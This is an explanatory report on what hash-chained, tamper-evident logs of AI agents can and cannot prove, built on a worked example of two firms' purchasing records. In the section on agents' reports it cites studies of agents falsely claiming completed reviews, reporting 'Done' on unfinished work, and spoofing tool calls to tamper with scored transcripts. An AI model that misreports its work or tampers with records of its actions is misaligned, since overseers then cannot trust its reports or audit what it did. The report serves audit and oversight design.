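# What tamper-evident logs cannot show: false entries and omitted actions

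## How a hash-chained log works and what it protects

A tamper-evident log is a record of events designed so that readers can detect any later change by calculation. The technique dates from the early 1990s and usually takes the form of a hash chain. Each entry in the chain contains a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone alters an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. Developers now use such logs for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and surrounding software, called the harness, carries them out by calling tools and outside services. The harness usually writes the log too. After an agent has deleted a database or placed an unwanted order, this log may be the main evidence of what happened, and the operator (the organisation that runs the agent and its harness) may have an interest in changing it.

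The hash chain works well against that sort of change, but it protects entries only once they are written. It cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness logged every action the agent took. A false entry is one that was untrue from the start, whether someone invented it, altered it before it was logged, or made a mistake. An omitted action is one that the agent took but that never reached the log.

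Many agent systems don't even protect their records against later changes. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which surveys ways of recording what agents do, found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it covers.

### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

Two firms serve as the example throughout. Firm A runs a purchasing agent that sends orders to the supply service of firm B, its counterparty (the organisation at the other end of the interaction). A's harness logs the orders the agent sends, and B's service keeps its own log of the orders it receives. A dispute has arisen over what A's agent ordered one morning, and for now the auditor has only A's log.

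A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, called the hash. The function is easy to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same hash. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who issued a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

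To build a chain, the harness hashes each new entry together with the hash of the one before. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \parallel X_i)$$

where $X_i$ is the new entry, $C_{i-1}$ the previous hash, $H$ the hash function, and the double bar means that one string follows the other. Firm A's log after three orders might look like this, with made-up hashes of four characters (a real one, from the common function SHA-256, has 64):

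| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, order to B: 40 boxes of gloves | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:15, order to B: 200 filters | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 09:31, order to B: 12 pumps | b04a | e593 |

Working systems closely follow this structure. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for authorising agents' tool calls from a separate machine. Each row of its log holds a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the system computes from the sequence number, the previous hash and the row's content.

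The last hash, e593, depends on b04a, which depends on 7c1e, so e593 fixes the contents of the whole log up to 09:31. Firm A can create a checkpoint by signing e593 and giving it to someone else to hold. The holder needs to store only this short string and learns nothing from it about gloves or pumps.

Many logs use a Merkle tree instead of a plain chain, or on top of one. The keeper hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, which depends on every entry. This makes proofs smaller. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, a keeper can prove that an entry belongs to a log of 80 million events using about 3 kilobytes of data, while a plain chain might need 800 megabytes.

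### Four tests on a three-entry chain

Suppose someone at firm A changes the 200 filters in entry 2 to 20. When the auditor recomputes the chain from the top, entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives 3d88 where the log has b04a. The check fails at entry 2, which shows the auditor where the chain broke. If the editor also overwrites b04a with 3d88, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because entry 3 still carries b04a as its previous hash.

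The editor can then recompute entry 3 on top of 3d88, which gives it a new hash, 61f7, and makes the whole chain consistent again. This takes very little computation for a log of ordinary size. Signatures do not prevent it, because firm A holds its own signing key and can sign the new hashes. Some systems compute the chain with a secret key, which stops an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key. It does not stop the operator, who has both the key and write access. A checkpoint does expose the rewrite, because firm A had sent e593 to firm B at 09:35 and the log now has 61f7 at the same position.

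Only a checkpoint that the keeper cannot reach protects the log against its own keeper. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI systems that design genomes, acknowledges that its own release lacks this protection. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain detects accidents and unprivileged tampering but not a rewrite by that administrator. Almost anyone else can hold the checkpoint. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes the oldest case still running at the time, a company called Surety, which had kept a hash chain since 1995 and printed its current hash in the New York Times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts one 32-byte checkpoint on a public blockchain for every 100 events, at an estimated cost of 2.30 dollars per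 100,000 events. The frequency of checkpoints also matters, because the keeper can still rewrite anything entered since the last one.

Now suppose firm A leaves the existing entries unchanged. At 09:47 the harness writes entry 4, an order to B for 500 valves that the agent never sent. The harness hashes the entry together with the previous hash, e593, to get 1ab6, then signs the result and sends B a new checkpoint. When the auditor recomputes the chain, every hash matches, the signature is valid and the result matches B's checkpoint. B cannot tell from the checkpoint that the log now includes an order it never received.

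At 09:52 the agent sends an order for 60 motors, and B ships them, but the harness doesn't log the order. The next logged event, an order for packing tape at 10:05, becomes entry 5 and carries 1ab6 as its previous hash. The numbers run from 1 to 5 without a gap because the harness assigns a number when it writes an entry, not when the agent acts. Everything verifies again. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that this would happen with any arrangement of signatures, chains and checkpoints over A's own entries.

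Nobody broke a hash or forged a signature in the last two tests, and neither case requires bad faith. A harness that crashes after sending an order but before recording it leaves the same log as one set up to conceal the motors.

### Rewriting, truncation and forking

A claim that a system "detects tampering" can be true of some faults and false of others, and discussions of log security often don't distinguish between them. The first two tests cover rewriting, in which the keeper changes existing entries. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint reveals such changes.

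Truncation means cutting entries off the end of a log. If firm A deletes entry 3 from the original table, the remaining two-entry log ends in b04a and still verifies. *BioFirewall* explains that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log is indistinguishable from one that is merely shorter. The remedy is again to keep something elsewhere, in this case the latest hash and the number of entries. Truncation resembles omission, since in both cases the auditor is missing an action. But a truncated entry was once in the log, and a checkpoint made while it was there depends on it, whereas no checkpoint ever depended on the 60 motors, which were never logged.

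A log is forked when its keeper shows different versions to different readers. Firm A might show the auditor the chain above and show its insurer a chain with the same entries 1 and 2 but only 2 pumps in entry 3. Each version is internally consistent, and each reader may hold a signed checkpoint that matches the version they were shown. The readers discover the contradiction only when they compare checkpoints.

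The methods detect these faults as designed. Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked their own recorder by editing, deleting and reordering entries and by forking the log, and report that the full system detected 100% of the attacks with no false alarms. The workloads were synthetic, and the result is roughly what the mathematics predicts, since each attack leaves the log inconsistent with a hash that someone already holds. The result is evidence that the prototype implements the method correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit "non-goal". The recorder guarantees the integrity of recorded events, "not that all events reach the recorder".

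That leaves entries that were false when written and actions that were never recorded, which are the subject of the rest of this report. Common grading schemes for log quality do not account for either problem. *Auditable Agents* ranks log integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Firm A's log would qualify for the top level despite its invented valves and missing motors.

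### What the original designs guarantee

The papers that introduced these logs state these limits clearly. Later descriptions tend to omit them, so an exact statement of them is useful.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to show when a document existed. Their model was the laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which a notary stamps from time to time. In the digital version a client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service. For the $n$th request the service returns a signed certificate

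$$C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n)$$

with the sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash $y_n$, and linking information

$$L_n = (t_{n-1}, id_{n-1}, y_{n-1}, H(L_{n-1}))$$

taken from the previous certificate. It then tells the client who made the next request. The service cannot date a document into the future, because the certificate would have to contain parts of requests that have not yet arrived. It cannot back-date one either, since the document's hash would have to appear in certificates that other clients already hold. The only way left to cheat, by Haber and Stornetta's account, is to prepare a whole false chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

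This establishes that a document existed by a certain time. Haber and Stornetta note that a time-stamp is generally evidence only against back-dating, because a document may have existed before anyone stamped it. They also suggest stamping a company's daily log of documents so that a later reader can detect both altered and destroyed ones. Their argument depends on the documents being what they call "tamper-unpredictable", meaning that the knowledge or the motive to tamper arises only long after the document is written. For example, a company may find out years later which of its memos are incriminating, when it is too late to change them undetected. An operator that knows at 09:52 that it wants no record of the motors does not meet this condition. Haber and Stornetta conjecture that no purely algorithmic method can give a document more credibility than time-stamping does.

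Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, start from a machine that is honest until an attacker takes it over, for example an electronic wallet that reports to a bank now and then. The machine begins with a secret key $A_0$, which the bank's trusted computer also knows. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then computes the next key by hashing the current one,

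$$A_{j+1} = H(\text{“Increment Hash”}, A_j)$$

and destroys the old one. An attacker who arrives after entry $t$ finds $A_{t+1}$ on the machine. Hashing does not run backwards, so the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys, and therefore cannot forge or alter the earlier entries. Deleting them is possible, but the trusted computer will notice when the machine next makes contact.

The guarantee covers only entries made before the attacker takes over the machine. After that, Schneier and Kelsey write, the machine will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write". They conclude that an attack may succeed without leaving any entry, so nobody can be certain from the log that a machine was still sound at a given time. They add that a careful attacker could even log a phony attack hours after the real one. Their scheme suits a wallet that a thief might break open, but it suits firm A's log much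 less well if firm A is the party under suspicion. A firm that controls the machine from the first entry can keep a copy of $A_0$ and recompute everything, so the guarantee covers none of its entries.

Crosby and Wallach treat the logger as untrusted throughout, without assuming an honest period. In their system, clients create events, the logger stores them and signs a new commitment (a checkpoint) after each one, and auditors check the logger. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. Auditors can demand two proofs from the logger: that a given event is in the log, and that an older commitment and a newer one are consistent about the events they both cover. Crosby and Wallach define a log as tamper-evident if no logger can pass both checks while showing two different events at the same position. This is a stronger guarantee than Schneier and Kelsey's, as long as somebody does the auditing.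 Anyone who controls the logger and knows that a commitment will never be checked can tamper with the events it covers.

The definition covers only log positions that already hold an entry. Crosby and Wallach mention that insiders may want to "perform unlogged activities", but the formal requirements don't cover events that no client submits. Crosby and Wallach trust the client only while it is inserting an event, and they accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage". The slides for their talk list among the design's limitations that it cannot prevent "junk" from being logged. In the example, A's harness is the client, so the design trusts it when it inserts the invented order for valves.

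### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have worked with the same two gaps for far longer than cryptographers and have settled names for them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatement, lists assertions that a company implicitly makes about its accounts and that an auditor may test one by one. Singapore's version, ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021), defines occurrence as meaning that the recorded transactions took place and belong to the entity, and completeness as meaning that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". The 500 valves are a failure of occurrence, and the 60 motors are a failure of completeness.

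The standard lists accuracy separately, for cases where the transaction is real but the amount is wrong. This distinction matters less for an agent's log. If the agent orders 200 filters and the harness records 20 at the time, the entry describes an order that nobody placed, so it is a false entry, like the one for the valves.

A log is complete only relative to a rule about what should be recorded. If the agent looks up a price and Firm A's order log does not record it, that omission makes the log incomplete only if someone has decided that price enquiries belong there.

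ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains to its exam candidates that auditors test the two assertions in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and traces them forward into the ledger. An auditor testing occurrence at firm A would take entry 4 and look for a sign at firm B that an order for valves arrived. An auditor testing completeness would have to start with B's dispatch records, find the 60 motors there, and search A's log for them, because A's log has no entry for the motors to start from.

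## False entries: records that are untrue when written

The entry for 500 valves is the simplest kind of false entry, because the agent sent no such order. Other false entries misreport something that did happen, which makes them harder to catch. When the harness records the order for 200 filters as 20, the auditor will find an order at B from the same minute and may not compare the quantities.

A log can also record a failed action as a success. Suppose that at 10:12 the agent tries to order 30 gaskets, B's service refuses because A has reached its credit limit, and the harness logs "30 gaskets ordered". The two firms exchanged messages at 10:12, so the entry looks well supported.

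At 10:20 the agent orders 8 compressors. B's service replies "accepted" but fails to save the order, and the harness copies the reply exactly. The log is then wrong about the compressors, even though the harness worked as intended. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) stages this situation for agents that operate a web browser. In one run, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online purchase and received a forged success response from the network. It declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The same agent completed the task when the response was not forged.

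A log can mislead even when every entry in it is true, and checking the entries one by one will not reveal the problem. Suppose A's rule is to log only the orders that B accepts, and B rejects the agent's first six orders for a restricted solvent but accepts the seventh. The log then shows one ordinary purchase and is complete under A's rule. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), a draft format for agents' records, calls a trail that contains only successes "survivorship-biased" and adds that such a trail cannot prove its gates (the checks meant to stop an action) ever fired.

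### What the agent said and what happened

The compressor entry is true if it reads "B's service replied 'accepted'" but false if it reads "B accepted the order". Similarly, if the agent writes "I have ordered the gaskets" when it has not, an entry that quotes the message is true, but one that the harness shortens to "gaskets ordered" is false. Even when the entry quotes the message, a reader can make the same mistake by taking it as proof that the gaskets were ordered.

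*MCAIR* (2026), which studies agents' reports on their own tasks, puts the distinction into symbols. Let $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ be 1 if the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and 0 if not. Let $\phi_{\text{report}}$ be 1 if its final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when

$$\phi_{\text{report}} > \phi_{\text{exec}}$$

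so an agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful.

Agents misreport their work often enough that nobody should treat their statements as records of events. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within each model's memory, and nobody obstructed the work or told the agents to hide anything. The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if just one line unique to it had reached the model. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

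Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. A log of Opus 5's reports would therefore contain more false entries, while a log of Grok 4.6's would contain more entries that are true but misleading. The false claims also hid real problems, since runs that made them missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had touched every file.

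Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work, because the rates come from only five tasks, which they made demanding on purpose and developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. Studies in other settings also found agents misreporting their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch, so the changes never reached it. Log entries for the merge, the tests and the push would be true, and only "Done" would be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented the actions it had performed. That percentage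 is a share of reported failures, not a rate per task.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports scores for false completion claims in its system cards (the documents it publishes with new models), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work. OpenAI attributed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and it reported reducing such claims by rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

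*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that navigate and handle objects, and found that many declared success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the success report as a default way to end the task. The test could not distinguish between these explanations, and neither could someone reading a log.

Smyth and colleagues caught the false claims by comparing them with the harness's record of tool calls, which a careful operator already keeps. This comparison works only if the agent cannot write to the record. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents who expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly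 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

### What signatures, timestamps and witnesses add

Designers often add layers of outside evidence to a log. Each layer establishes something about an entry, but not that the entry is true. For example, once firm A signs entry 4, it cannot later deny having stated that it ordered 500 valves.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general design for such layers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. In this design, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own registration rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a signed proof of inclusion. It may examine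 the content but doesn't have to, and it may receive only a hash of large or sensitive material. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, "either intentionally or unintentionally", and that registration proves only that an issuer produced the statement. They claim that the design holds dishonest issuers accountable. If someone later shows that the valves order never existed, firm A cannot withdraw or quietly correct its entry, but the evidence must first be found outside the log.

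The service also records when it added the statement, which serves the same purpose as Haber and Stornetta's time-stamp. But the signer chooses the time written inside the entry. Firm A could register an entry at 09:48 claiming it sent an order at 07:00, and the registration time would not contradict that claim.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) applies this architecture to agents, with one signed record for each action. Toraman calls these records receipts, but the party that ran the agent issues them, so in the example A would sign them, not B. The draft is an individual proposal without formal standing at the IETF. It is useful here mainly because it describes in detail what a valid record does not establish.

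Toraman says a record does not prove that the agent was correct, that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that a named person approved the action beforehand, or that any physical effect followed. A record naming an approver who never held a key passes verification just as one naming the real approver does. The verdict "EXECUTED" means only that the agent's side dispatched or attempted the action, so the record for the refused gaskets would be true, provided the reader knows that definition. An inclusion proof shows only that the record is in the version of the log that the service presented, which may be one branch of a fork.

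Toraman also reports that verification software may check little of a record's content. He made five records with contradictory or impossible contents and gave them to five verifying programs. One record came from a simulated agent but described a real execution, and another carried a date in the thirteenth month. All five programs returned "VALID" for every record. The new draft forbids such records, but the programs did not yet enforce its rules. Stricter programs would reject the thirteenth month but would still accept an invented order with a plausible date and consistent fields.

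Witness co-signing can go further, depending on what the witnesses do. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes CoSi, a protocol in which an authority sends each statement to a group of independent witnesses before clients will accept it. CoSi combines the witnesses' signatures into one short signature, and a prototype did this for about 8,000 witnesses in roughly two seconds. The combined signature shows that the witnesses saw the statement and did not immediately find it erroneous.

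The witnesses mainly ensure that the statement becomes public, but Syta and colleagues also want them to check its content where they can. A witness might compare a timestamp with its own clock, or rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the version awaiting signature. Because some checks take a long time, they suggest collecting two signatures, one for "seen" and one for "validated". A witness that cannot finish its checks in time would withhold the second.

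A witness can validate only what it has some means of knowing. A certificate authority, for example, certifies that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and Syta and colleagues point out that it may be the only party with the information to verify this. Eight thousand witnesses could confirm that A's entry 4 follows entry 3 and has a plausible time, but none of them would know whether firm A sent an order for valves at 09:47 unless B were among them.

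### Testing the content without firm B

An auditor can check an entry without B's cooperation by replaying the harness, re-running the language model, or examining the state of the world afterwards. These checks would give the following results for A's morning.

| False or misleading record | Replaying the harness | Re-running the model | Examining the resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented order (500 valves) | Catches it, unless A also invented the inputs | Catches invented model output, unless A obtained it with an invented prompt | Catches it if a real order would have left a trace |
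| Altered quantity (200 filters entered as 20) | Catches it if the logged inputs still lead to 200 | Can catch it if A altered the model's output | Catches it if someone can count the filters |
| Refusal entered as success (30 gaskets) | Catches it if the log holds B's refusal | Misses it | Catches it once delivery is due |
| Copied false reply (8 compressors) | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it once delivery is due |
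| Only accepted orders logged | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

#### Replaying the harness and its tools

Deterministic replay relies on a program giving the same outputs whenever it gets the same inputs. The harness is ordinary software, so if the log holds all its inputs, including outside replies and clock readings, an auditor with a trusted copy of the program can rerun the harness. If the model asked for 200 filters, the replayed harness will send an order for 200, which will not match the 20 in the log.

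But replay takes the logged inputs as given. Firm A could support its valves order by logging an invented stock reading of three valves left and then an invented model output, and the replay would produce an order for 500. With the compressors, the auditor feeds in the same "accepted" and gets the same wrong entry.

If a tool call can be safely repeated, the auditor can test the tool's answer too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) recommends logging the calls and results of repeatable tools and checking agents' answers against them. The log needs to record the tool's result separately from the value the agent used, because the two can differ. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted values. The most common discrepancy was that the model replaced the bad value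 without calling the calculator again, so its final answer could be right even though the logged tool result was wrong. The auditor can't use repetition to check calls to B's ordering service, because each repeated call would place another order.

#### Re-running the model

Replay is harder for the language model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated inferences on the same input and found that 16 of 20 repeats matched token for token (a token is a word or piece of a word). One changed token can change everything after it, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains, so requiring the replay to match the logged output exactly would make honest operators look dishonest.

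One solution is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) fixes the model, hardware, prompt, random seed and decoding settings. Honest repeats therefore agree bit for bit, and any difference counts as a fault. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that exact recomputation is possible even on different graphics processors if the operator keeps the right information about the original run.

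Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, instead measure how far the logged output departs from a trusted run. At each position a model assigns a score $\ell_i$ to every possible token $i$. The sampling software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise and compute

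$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The verifier feeds the logged text back through the model, so that one mismatch does not derail the rest, and calculates for each logged token $t^*$

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

Each token's score is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token, and it grows as the verifier's run favours a different one. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them all, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

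With honest operators, more than 98% of tokens matched. Operators often compress models to 4-bit numbers to save money, and Karvonen and colleagues detected this compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. For one of their three models, the standard measure could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when they pooled honest runs from different hardware.

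These tests concern faults that affect a model's whole output. An operator who changes 200 to 20 in one logged message alters perhaps one token. That token might show a large $\delta$, but the averaging and the cap would both reduce its effect, and Karvonen and colleagues note that single tokens usually carry too little signal for a reliable decision. Their results therefore support using the method to check which model ran much more than using it to check one figure in an order.

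A verifier can check a cryptographic proof of the computation without holding the model, but producing the proof is slow. For one inference with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, *Seal, Then Sample* reports that running the computation and proving a sample of it (five of 163 chunks) took about 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

None of these methods tests whether the prompt described anything real. Firm A could ask the model to order 500 valves, log the prompt and the answer, and never send the order, and every token would still match. Some schemes detect a prompt swapped after the run, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a 48% improvement over an earlier method at detecting forged prompts. These schemes tie the output to the prompt the model received, but they don't show that the prompt was true. Schemes that compare only the model's internal activations establish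 even less. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, compute its activations and score perfectly. Even a perfect method would not detect the unfaithful reports that Smyth and colleagues collected, because it could confirm that the model wrote "I reviewed every file" but not whether the model had reviewed them.

#### Examining the resulting state

The most direct check is to look at what the action should have changed. If A's storeroom has no gaskets a week after delivery was due, the entry for them is doubtful no matter what the harness, the model or B's reply indicated. In the browser test, opening the order-status page would have exposed the forged response.

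How much an audit catches depends on where the auditor looks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that had to turn a text field on a web page into a drop-down list. The agent changed one component, ran a build and reported that all changes were in place. The build succeeded, but only an inspection of the page showed that its add and edit controls still used text fields. The auditor also needs a correct description of the expected result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* audited a set of test tasks and found that the stored answer contradicted the question in 38% of those it could verify.

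Many actions leave nothing to inspect. A price enquiry changes no stock, and someone may have used up the filters before the auditor counts them. Even when an action leaves a trace, the trace may not identify its cause. Forty boxes of gloves on a shelf could have come from the agent's order or from an employee's telephone call. An empty shelf could mean that A's agent never sent the order for valves, or that B received the order and never shipped them.

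## Omitted actions: why a missing entry leaves no trace

An auditor who replays the harness, re-runs the model or counts stock in the storeroom starts from an entry in firm A's log. The agent's 09:52 order for 60 motors has no entry, so the auditor has nothing to replay, no quantity to compare, and no reason to ask about motors.

Some actions are missing from the log because they never pass through the software that keeps it. If A's agent writes a script that sends the order straight to B's service, the harness may log that the script ran but not that it ordered motors. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their Agent Flight Recorder, which can record only tool calls that pass through its gateway.

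Other actions go through the harness as usual, but their entries never reach the log. The harness may crash after sending an order but before logging it, the disk may be full, or someone at A may have set the harness not to log orders above a certain price.

An entry can also lack a field the auditor needs. If A's log held the line "09:52, order to B" with no item or quantity, the auditor couldn't tell whether the order broke the agent's spending limit. *Auditable Agents* measures these two properties separately. Its action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and its record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the record cannot show whether anyone broke the rule. A logging standard may not require the fields a rule depends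 on. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, a draft IETF standard on AI agent identity, include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

A firm can also lose a record it once had. The log was complete when the harness wrote it, so the loss is a failure of record-keeping and does not show that nothing happened in the period it covered. In *HANSARD*, a design for recording multi-agent systems, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose that the operator seal a "readiness profile" before the system starts, listing the channels the system will record and the known channels it won't. A court can then distinguish evidence the operator never arranged to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

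### Two histories that leave the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that A's own records can never show that they are complete. The proof is short, and most of its substance is in the premises.

The audit concerns claims that every action of a certain kind complied with a certain policy. Before looking at any records, the auditor and the operator agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that an action broke the policy. It is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

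The model makes four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot control this writer or alter or forge its records.
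- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- If a record counts as complete, nothing of the kind it covers is missing from it for the time in question.

A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

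Suppose firm A claims that every order its agent sent to B that morning stayed within the spending limit. In world $w_1$, the agent orders gloves, filters, pumps and packing tape, all within the limit, and the harness logs all four orders. In world $w_2$, the agent sends the same four orders and also orders the motors, which exceed the limit, and the harness leaves the motors out. The claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. Write $R(w)$ for the records that the auditor reads in world $w$. If those are A's log alone, then

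$$R(w_1) = R(w_2)$$

down to the last hash. The rule works only from the records, so it must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, which leaves "undecidable".

More generally, in any world where the claim is true, the audited party could have taken one more action that broke the policy and left it out of its log. If that action would not have changed the independent records, the rule has the same input in both cases, so it cannot soundly return "supported". A sound rule that uses only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because the audited party computes them from the entries it wrote, which are the same in both cases.

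In the model, the audited party omits actions but never invents them, so the invented order for 500 valves appears in neither world and the proof does not cover false entries. Dropping that assumption would only add worlds for the auditor to exclude, so "supported" would be no easier to reach. "Contradicted" would be harder to reach, because an entry in A's log for an order above the limit would no longer prove that the agent had sent one.

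Soundness is also a strict standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong. Financial auditors accept some risk of error, and an auditor who has found A honest for years may reasonably think $w_1$ much more likely than $w_2$. But that judgement comes from the auditor's knowledge of A, and the log would look the same if it were mistaken. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves aside sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), which a professional audit would have to address.

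### Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it

A single exception can refute a claim about every action. If B produces an authentic order for 60 motors from A's agent, the claim about the spending limit is false, even if A has lost other records. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any order above the limit.

The claim that a person approved every email is a little harder to refute, because the auditor must find an email and also establish that no approval for it exists. Establishing this requires an approval log that is complete for the whole period in which someone could have given the approval, and whoever exports the log must hand over every matching entry. Completeness is easier to achieve here, because an independent server can write the log entry at the moment it issues each approval.

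### One claim about email in five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these verdicts to a case with records invented for teaching. A firm's agent summarises documents from a case folder and emails them out, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the auditor restates it as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

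The records come from three logs: the agent's log of what it sends, an authorization server's log of the grants it issues, and a mail gateway's log of every external email it delivers.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration shows what the agent could do, not what it sent.

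In state B, all three logs are consistent about an email labelled tx-19. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. This email met the policy, but the March claim lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery in the gateway's log.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log holds no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete, this one email makes the March claim false, regardless of any evidence about the other emails. The user may have clicked "confirm" and intended to send it, but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, and the policy requires a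 grant from the server. Approvals that only the audited party records can never support the claim, by the same argument from two histories.

In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across the logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. These gaps in the records do not show that approval was missing, so the verdict on this email is undecidable rather than a violation. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

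State E resembles the case of the motors. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. We can't tell which happened until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the email. The gateway is also less independent than firm B would be, because the separate team that runs it still works for the firm that made the claim.

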